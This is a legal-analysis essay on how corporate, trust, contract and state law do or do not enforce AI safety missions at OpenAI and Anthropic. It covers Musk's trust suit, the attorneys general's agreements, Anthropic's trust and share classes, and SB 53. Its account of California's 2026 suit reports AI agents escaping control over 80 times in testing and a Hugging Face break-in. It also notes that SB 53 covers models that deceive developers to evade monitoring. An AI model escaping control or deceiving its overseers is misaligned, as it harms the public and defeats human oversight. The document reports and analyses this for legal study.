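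Brody (2004), in *Whose Public?*, objects to this kind of enforcement because a nonprofit serves the beneficiaries its founders, funders and board chose, and those beneficiaries are not necessarily the people who elect the attorney general. The objection would be strong if California tried to reserve the OpenAI Foundation's money for Californians, since the Foundation's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but it has little force when an attorney general asks the Foundation to follow its own purpose. The 2025 memorandum protects the mission but also favors California, by praising OpenAI's contribution to the state's jobs and tax revenue and keeping OpenAI's headquarters there.

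### Elon Musk's charitable trust claim

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, in federal court in California. He claimed they held his gifts in a charitable trust and breached it by effectively turning the nonprofit into a closed, for-profit business.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as saying that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up". But Fortune (2025) reported that if Musk's gifts had created a trust, she seemed inclined to stop the for-profit from leaving the nonprofit's control. Even a trust covering only donated money could therefore have protected OpenAI's structure.

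In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge sent the trust claim to trial in an order of 15 January 2026. She applied California trust law, which required Musk to show that he intended to create a trust, that it held property and that it had a charitable purpose.

The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to enforce a trust. The California Supreme Court held in 1964 that people other than the attorney general can sue if they have a "sufficient special interest". In 2005 an appeal court let a foundation that had paid for a professorship at UCLA enforce the conditions of its gift. The current Restatement expressly includes the settlor, the person who created the trust, among those who can sue. It also did not matter that Musk had donated largely through donor-advised funds, accounts run by other charities that legally own the money, because he had advised the charities to give it to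 OpenAI and they had done so.

OpenAI also argued that the internal affairs doctrine barred applying section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, on who may sue over a charitable trust, to a Delaware nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in a footnote, citing *Lidow* for the rule that the doctrine does not apply where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main offices there and had allegedly breached its duties there.

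This is the most direct ruling on whether California law can govern a claim about OpenAI's charitable purpose, but a federal trial judge's reading of California law doesn't bind California courts, and the footnote doesn't discuss section 2116. Its reasoning suits a donor's claim, because a gift, much like a contract, is a transaction with someone outside the corporation. It would be harder to extend to a claim that the Foundation's directors misjudged the danger of a model, because that claim concerns how they did their jobs.

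The trust Musk claimed would also have done little for safety. He said his gifts were conditional on OpenAI making its work open source and remaining a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had given the money for its general purposes, and the judge left that dispute for trial. The founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but Musk did not present this as a condition of his gifts. A victory for him might have made some models more dangerous, since a company that publishes a model can't easily withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards.

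### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury never reached those questions because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours after three weeks of testimony. According to the Daily Journal, the time limit for breach of charitable trust is three years, so his claim failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had evidence that Altman sent him the terms of the planned for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk said he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023.

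The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to reach a different conclusion. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted its finding the same day. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). The judge had suggested that he would struggle to win an appeal.

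The verdict did not settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached one, or whether California law governs the duties of the nonprofit's directors. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted unfairly by hiring away its staff for a rival business.

The time limit depended on what Musk knew, so the verdict does not automatically stop another donor or an attorney general from suing. Another early donor who read the news in 2019 would probably face the same time-limit problem if they sued over the same events. A later breach, such as the Foundation giving up control of OpenAI Group, would probably start a new time limit.

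### The October 2025 memorandum

California's attorney general has a more practical instrument than a disputed trust. The memorandum of 27 October 2025 is an agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of terms. Several of them refer to Delaware law:

- **Paragraph 1** keeps the headquarters of the Foundation and OpenAI Group in California, subject to the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law.
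- **Paragraph 5** states that the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public beneficiaries "in accordance with Delaware law". They must support the mission and act with the loyalty and care that Delaware requires.
- **Paragraph 6** requires the board to make the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose as its certificate of incorporation provides.
- **Paragraph 8** describes the safety and security clause in OpenAI Group's certificate as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law.

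Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes under it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California can enforce the Foundation's promise in its own court, even though Delaware fiduciary law defines much of that promise. Directors who betray the mission breach their duties under Delaware law and also put the Foundation in breach of its agreement with California. The attorney general can sue under the agreement without proving that the Foundation holds its shares in trust or that California law overrides the internal affairs doctrine.

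The attorney general would still have to prove the breach. A San Francisco judge would look to Delaware decisions such as *Oberly* to decide what the directors owed, and those decisions protect directors who make an honest and informed choice. California could argue that paragraph 5 goes further, because its requirement to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" does not mention Delaware. OpenAI would answer that the same sentence describes how directors fulfil their fiduciary duties, which the paragraph has already defined by Delaware law. OpenAI's reading seems better.

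In paragraph 1, by contrast, Delaware law provides an exception to the Foundation's promise to stay. If the directors honestly concluded that moving to Texas would serve the mission, they could argue that their Delaware duties released the Foundation from that promise.

OpenAI might also argue that the terms are not promises, since the memorandum calls them "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact. That argument would probably fail for most of the terms, because the list begins "It is therefore agreed" and sets out what OpenAI "will" or "shall" do. But paragraph 8 only records what OpenAI Group's certificate contains. OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum, so if its board ignored the safety and security clause, California would have to show that the Foundation broke paragraph 5 or 6 by leaving those directors in office.

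Under paragraph 19, the attorney general must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay reasonable costs for any experts the attorney general hires. The attorney general cannot veto the change but can use the notice period to prepare a case and ask a judge for an injunction, which would require a legal ground such as a breach of the directors' duties.

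The memorandum has no clause on remedies, so ordinary contract law would presumably apply. California would struggle to show that a broken promise had cost it money, so the useful remedy would be a court order requiring OpenAI to keep it. If OpenAI had given the attorney general false information, California could also argue that its agreement not to object no longer held, because paragraph 22 makes that agreement depend on the information. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo the restructuring now that new investors have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI Group.

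Some of the terms are much easier to enforce than a fiduciary duty, because a judge can easily tell whether a meeting took place or a report appeared. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet them every quarter. Not For Private Gain said in November 2025 that these terms might produce more oversight in practice than before the restructuring, even though the attorneys general had lost some legal authority because the nonprofit no longer managed the business directly. No reported decision appears to interpret the memorandum.

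### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained many of the same commitments but gave her approval in a different form. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitments as a condition of its Statement of No Objection, which on its face is a regulator's decision not to challenge a transaction. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025) also refers to an "agreement", but a press office's choice of words is weak evidence that OpenAI made binding promises to Delaware. If it did, Jennings could sue on them as California can.

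| | California's memorandum | Delaware's Statement of No Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A signed agreement with the nonprofit | A decision not to object, made on conditions |
| Court for disputes | Superior Court in San Francisco | None named in Delaware's announcement, but the Court of Chancery hears claims about directors' duties |
| Notice of major changes | 21 days for four listed changes | "Advance notice" of significant changes in corporate governance |
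| Likely claim if OpenAI breaks a commitment | Breach of the agreement | Breach of the directors' duties to the charity |
| Likely remedy | An order to keep the promise | An order to the directors, or their removal |

Delaware has less need for a contract, because its attorney general can already sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty. Breaking a condition would not automatically breach that duty, but it would be useful evidence of a breach. If the Foundation had promised to keep control of the Safety and Security Committee and then gave that control to OpenAI Group, its directors would have to explain how that served the mission.

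The two states could also disagree. Under *Oberly*, a Delaware attorney general who leaves a conflicted transaction unchallenged in effect ratifies it for the beneficiaries. If Delaware accepted such a deal and California sued over it, OpenAI could argue that the San Francisco court had no breach of Delaware law left to find. California could reply that a Delaware official cannot waive a promise made to California. That reply seems sound for specific terms such as notice and reporting, but doubtful for duties that the memorandum defines by Delaware law.

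### Two ways to weaken the committee

California is better placed to stop the Foundation from giving up its powers than to stop it from using them badly.

Suppose the Foundation proposes to sell the Safety and Security Committee's approval right back to OpenAI Group in return for more shares. California could argue that the right is charitable property, which the Foundation must keep for its purpose. It could also compare the committee's powers before and after the deal, and it could sue under paragraph 5 before the deal closed. However, the sale is not clearly one of the four changes that require 21 days' notice. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period. The attorney general might therefore get only a few days' warning of the sale, compared with three weeks for a move of OpenAI's headquarters to Texas.

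Suppose the committee keeps its veto but approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A trust claim fits badly because no property has changed hands, though California could argue that the committee had misused a power it held for charity. The claim under paragraph 5 is better, but the attorney general would have to prove why the members approved the model. The attorney general would also have to learn of the decision in time, and the memorandum does not require notice of individual releases. If the attorney general found out only after the release, a judge could order the Foundation's directors to follow their duties in future, but could do little about a model that people had already used or copied.

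## Anthropic's trust: a power to elect directors in place of a duty

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can supervise OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company, but no charity controls Anthropic. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation names a public benefit, and its directors are subject only to the ordinary balancing requirement, even on safety. Anthropic relies instead on trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors.

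### Why Anthropic added a trust

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The word "responsibly" makes care part of the benefit. OpenAI Group's certificate does not include safety in its stated benefit, but it does require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Anthropic's certificate, as Fried and Reiter point out, does not specify how directors should weigh the benefit against profit. If the San Francisco company had Anthropic's certificate, its board could still release the model early and claim the section 365(b) safe harbor.

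In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic explained why it thought PBC status was not enough. The law lets directors weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. The public also lacks the contracts through which customers and suppliers can bargain for protection. Anthropic expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people without such contracts. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", so that most directors would answer to someone other than investors.

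That stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It owns one share of Class T stock, which carries no right to profits and never expires. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors, with the number to rise in stages until 2027 at the latest. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trustees gained the power to elect a majority early. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the Trust now elects four of seven directors, but one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trustees could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

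The Trust has five positions for trustees, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees appoint their own colleagues by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
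- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Shah is the only remaining trustee of the five Anthropic's board chose in 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the list of trustees supports that view. The law professor Kevin Frazier, interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

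### What the trustees can do about a dangerous model

The trustees cannot halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board, and a contract lets them ask Anthropic for information and resources. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

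The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. Examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, who read the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 before its listing, include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Fried and Reiter found that an earlier version required five days' notice and did not require notice of a change to the public benefit. Their comparison table lists a Trust veto over such a change, but they write in the text that the Trust has no such veto.

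If Anthropic's board faced the San Francisco decision and voted to release the model now, trustees who disagreed would have to remove some or all of their four directors, find replacements and hope that the new board met before the launch. If executives made the decision without consulting the board, the trustees might learn of it from the announcement. Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

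The threat of removal may influence directors long before that, but only if the trustees keep their board seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For more than four months, the Trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board but had only three directors on it, the same number as stockholders had elected. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

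### Which law governs the trustees

Corporate law, trust law and contract law all apply to this arrangement, but to different relationships.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware corporate law governs the directors' duties, and Anthropic's Nasdaq listing takes it outside section 2115 of California's Corporations Code. The four directors elected by the Trust owe the same duties to the company and its stockholders as the other three. The trustees can choose directors who care about safety, but they cannot change those duties. A director who voted for a delay only because the trustees wanted one would not have done the balancing that the duty requires.

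Trust law governs the trustees. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows to exist for a stated aim instead of particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust's purpose mirrors the company's. They designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they knew the documents but were not neutral. By their account, the trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Trustees who ignored profit could breach their duty, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors must consider only the mission.

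That duty arises inside the trust, not the corporation, so the internal affairs doctrine does not decide which law governs it. Delaware law applies because the people who set up the Trust chose it. They also appointed an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow powers, to secure that choice and the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. Without that appointment, a trust that owns one share in a company run from San Francisco might have had little connection with Delaware.

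The internal affairs doctrine does apply to the trustees as stockholders, so a dispute over whether they validly elected a director would be an internal affair. Because the trustees choose a majority of the board, the Trust is probably also a controlling stockholder with duties to the company and its other investors, though trustees with no financial stake have little reason to exploit that position. A forum clause in a company's certificate of incorporation could send internal-affairs claims to Delaware, but it would not clearly cover a claim that the trustees breached the trust agreement.

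Contract law governs the agreements between the Trust and others. The certificate that loops read refers to a voting agreement, unpublished at the time, that might require the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way. Normally only the parties to such an agreement can enforce it.

Very few people can enforce the trustees' own duty. Morley and his co-authors name the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company is unlikely to sue the trustees, since they elect most of its board. Stockholders are more independent, but the duty includes stockholders' financial interests, so they could sue over too much caution as well as too little.

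If Anthropic's trust were charitable, an attorney general could enforce it. Fried and Reiter classify it as noncharitable, and a trust that must look after investors' returns could hardly be charitable. The hospital attacked with a new model would therefore have no claim against Anthropic's trustees for neglecting the mission, just as it has none against the directors.

### The supermajority and the stock market listing

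The original design allowed three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, a power that Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows, but Anthropic had not disclosed the figure when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026.

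The certificate of September 2026 did not contain the failsafe. Under that document, even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. The blogger loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement. Because that agreement was not public in early October, outsiders could not tell how many votes would end the structure, which is a serious weakness in one meant to reassure the public.

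With the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, and issuing new stock cannot dilute that percentage. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of Class A stockholders, the class sold to the public. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

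Employees other than the founders received Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to use this stock for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On that reading, the listing moved this failsafe from outside investors to people who work at Anthropic.

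The conclusion is the same if the failsafe depends on general voting power. All the Class A stock together has 49.9% of the vote, so its holders could not reach any supermajority without the founders. If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or one-third of the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, would supply part of that.

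If the trust agreement counted shares instead of votes, Amazon and Google would have a large say in whether the Trust survived, and the Class F share would have almost no effect. The two companies own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, respectively, in Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters.

Anthropic warned investors that they would have little influence. According to Lichtenberg, its filing said that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a warning that the governance structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought stock after reading these warnings would struggle to argue that Anthropic had misled them if its board later delayed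 a model. But the warnings that directors may put the mission first don't give anyone a right to make them do so.

### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter would see some danger in a trust that nobody could remove. They call people like Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", because such trustees choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics usually say that guardians do too little, since the company needs money and its staff hold stock. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A goal such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no company can reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody can dismiss them for misjudging it.

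Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. Those directors protected the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years.

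In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, boycotts and lawsuits followed, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had therefore hurt investors and brought about the sales they opposed, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

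Their other example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. They think the failsafe may explain why Anthropic has had no similar crisis, though they admit the company's youth or the people involved might explain it equally well. Trustees who know stockholders can remove them will avoid extreme decisions, so the power can protect investors even if nobody uses it.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and both can be interpreted differently. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. At Ben & Jerry's, the mission failed because Unilever could work around the directors. Directors with full control of the licence might have hurt investors just as much but achieved their aims. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns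 about safety. If that is right, we can learn little from it about what happens when guardians take a safety mission too seriously.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the failsafe also makes trustees more likely to do too little, because they may fear removal. They reply that investors would probably not remove trustees when humanity was really in danger, whether from conviction or from fear of public criticism and government intervention. That assumes investors can recognise the danger. In the San Francisco case, investors facing the cost of a three-month delay could sincerely regard the testers as alarmist. The failsafe therefore weakens the trustees' independence in the kind of dispute where it matters most.

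Anthropic defended the failsafe on more practical grounds. It called the Trust an experiment and thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a structure right the first time. A trust that nobody could change might preserve a mistake, so the company made changes easier at the start and harder as the technology became more powerful. It saw the trustees' job as preparing for extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks and not simply to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually supported each other.

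The listing complicates both sides of this argument. Fried and Reiter noted that founders willing to give up profit could block the failsafe, but they expected a stock market listing to dilute the founders' stake and weaken that ability. The Class F share instead increased the founders' voting power. If the failsafe now depends on the founders, outside investors have lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued, and the mission faces less risk from investors and more from the founders.

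There is some reason to trust the founders with that power. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity, and the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic also told investors that it had given up commercially attractive image and video models to save computing power for research and safety. Those decisions suggest that its leaders will forgo some revenue, but they are not evidence of what the trustees would do if the leaders wanted to move faster than the trustees thought safe.

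The arrangement may change again when the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, Class A stockholders would presumably hold the general vote and could therefore elect three directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. But if the failsafe power to remove the trustees comes with the general vote, outside investors would regain that power too.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

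OpenAI's arrangement gives the mission more legal protection on almost every point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, stockholders and people affected |
| Duty of those who choose the directors | Serve the mission alone | Pursue the same balance as the company |
| Appointment of directors | The Foundation appoints and can remove all of them | The Trust elects four of seven, one with an additional approval |
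| Veto over a release | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | None |
| Outside enforcer | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, mainly against the Foundation | No public official with a similar role |
| Stockholders' power to end the arrangement | None | Yes, by a supermajority, though the founders may now control it |

The veto is probably the most important difference. OpenAI's committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone, and it has delayed releases. Anthropic's trustees can change a board decision only by replacing directors, which is slow and provokes an open fight. A trustee who favors a three-month delay may not think it worth removing four directors.

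Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company than OpenAI's Foundation is. Anthropic's trustees own no stake in the company, and none of the directors they had appointed by early 2026 was also a trustee. The boards of OpenAI's Foundation and company overlap, and the Foundation gains when the company's value rises. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have, but she told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

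## Safety obligations that do not come from corporate law

A hospital attacked with a new OpenAI or Anthropic model may have a claim against the company, but it cannot sue the directors for neglecting the safety mission. A state whose residents the company endangered may also have a claim against the company. These claims rest on laws that apply to a developer wherever it is incorporated and whether or not it has a mission. The same laws also affect directors' duties under Delaware law, because directors may not knowingly cause the company to break them.

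### Where internal affairs end

*Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020) is the leading Delaware decision on claims at the edge of internal affairs. When Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix went public in 2017, their certificates of incorporation required claims under the Securities Act of 1933 to be brought in federal court. The Act lets buyers of newly offered stock sue over a misleading registration statement. A stockholder argued that a certificate can regulate only claims that arise from corporate law. The Court of Chancery agreed, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed.

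The court placed claims on a continuum from internal affairs, which only the state of incorporation may regulate, to external claims, such as a visitor's claim for an injury on the company's premises or a dispute over a commercial contract. A certificate cannot regulate external claims because they have nothing to do with the relationship between a company and its stockholders. Claims about a misleading prospectus fall in between, in what the court called the "Outer Band". They arise from what the board tells stockholders, so the certificate may choose the court that hears them, but federal law still governs them.

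*The Corporate Contract and the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) points out that corporate law had not recognised such a band before. Delaware wrote the court's approach into its statute in 2025, according to Saul Ewing's *2025 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law and Alternative Entity Statutes*. The state also barred bylaws that make stockholders pay the company's legal fees in either kind of suit, which removes one risk for a stockholder who sues over a safety mission and loses.

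Five complaints about the San Francisco company would fall as follows.

| Complaint | Type of claim | Governing law | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors never balanced the three interests | Internal | Delaware corporate law | Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold |
| The prospectus described safety tests that never took place | Outer Band | Federal securities law | Buyers of the stock |
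| The company falsely told customers that it monitored every test | External | Usually a state consumer law | Customers and public officials |
| Its tests endanger computer networks that the public relies on | External | State nuisance law | Mainly public officials |
| It broke the safety framework it published under California's SB 53 | External | That statute | California's attorney general |

One false sentence can support several of these claims. Suppose the company falsely writes that it releases no model until its testers have finished. A customer who relied on the sentence might have a consumer claim. If the sentence was in the registration statement, buyers of the stock would need to show only that it was materially false, not that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors would be personally liable unless they proved they had checked it with due diligence. This liability is much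 stricter than anything in the PBC statute, but it compensates investors for losses on their shares and would not help the hospital.

The line also keeps plaintiffs from treating every external wrong as a breach of fiduciary duty. In *Brola v. Lundgren* (Will, 2025), a director of a small Delaware company had sexually harassed two employees, who won judgments of more than $1.8 million in New York. The other director sued him on the company's behalf, arguing that harassment is selfish and therefore disloyal. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the case. Will wrote that this theory would make a fistfight in the breakroom an internal affair, and New York's employment law had already supplied a remedy. But Will counted "oversight of enterprise-level risks" among the matters that Delaware law governs. A board might therefore breach its fiduciary duty by failing to watch for harm to a hospital,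 although the harm is not itself a breach.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes. The state's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

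Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its own policies and put growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He says it responded with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

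Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Bonta's office. Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Reportedly, no court had ruled on any of the state's claims by early December, so they remain allegations.

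The caption names no director and cites no law on directors' duties, which spares the state several difficulties. OpenAI cannot use the internal affairs doctrine to substitute Delaware law, because the claims concern how the company treated its customers and the public. The state does not need to own OpenAI stock to sue. The business judgment rule, the section 365(b) safe harbor and the exculpation clause protect directors accused of breaching their duties, not a company accused of misleading the public. Bonta does not have to prove what the board was thinking when the tests resumed, or argue about what the October 2025 memorandum means by duties "in accordance with Delaware law". The state can also sue OpenAI Group directly, although its authority over the mission applies mainly to the Foundation.

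California must instead show that particular statements were misleading, or that the testing is a nuisance. OpenAI could argue that the attack ended in July and that nuisance law was never meant for software. California could point to the later incidents, and to a 2017 appeal decision that held paint companies liable in nuisance for promoting lead paint for use in homes. A victory for California might make OpenAI test its models more safely, but it would not establish that the directors owed any duty to the mission.

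Other plaintiffs have also chosen external claims. Eight more states, including Arizona and Nebraska, announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Those suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. A mission claim could not have reached all five, because Meta's certificate contains no mission. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must have lost money or property to sue under the unfair competition law, because they are private plaintiffs.

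### SB 53 and the published safety framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, regardless of where they are incorporated. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The statute requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per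 violation.

Suppose the San Francisco company's framework promises not to release a model until testers have finished assessing whether it could help with a catastrophic cyberattack. The board reads the unfinished report, balances the three interests and releases the model. Section 365(b) would very probably protect the directors, but the company would have violated SB 53. The attorney general would only have to show that the company released the model before the testers had finished.

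This obligation differs from a mission duty because the company owes it to the state, and breach does not depend on the directors' motives or on how carefully they deliberated. It is also only as demanding as the company makes it, because a developer can make vague promises and can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A fixed penalty of $1 million is small beside the $270 million the company gains from the release.

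SB 53's reporting rules do not cover every break-in. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on whether it met the deception test.

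The caption of Bonta's suit does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

### How outside law changes what directors owe

Even directors who care only about profit have to consider the company's legal liability. In the San Francisco example, the three-month delay was worth its cost if directors valued a dollar of outsiders' losses at more than 60 cents. By the same arithmetic, the delay saves the company money if courts would make it pay more than 60% of the losses outsiders would suffer without the delay. Courts and legislatures set that share, regardless of how much weight directors choose to give outsiders.

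Liability stops working as a deterrent when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, because a company that would be bankrupt either way has no financial reason to treat an enormous disaster as worse than a large one. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

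Delaware law does not let directors knowingly break the law, even if the profit exceeds the penalty. As Leo Strine wrote in *Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company with a terrible safety record, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." If the San Francisco company's lawyers told the board that the release would violate SB 53, the directors could not justify it by expecting to earn more than the $1 million penalty. Going ahead anyway would be disloyal, and exculpation does not cover disloyalty. SB 53 can thus turn a promise in a company's own framework into something close to a fiduciary duty, but not if the lawyers honestly but wrongly advised that the framework allowed the release.

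### The duty of oversight

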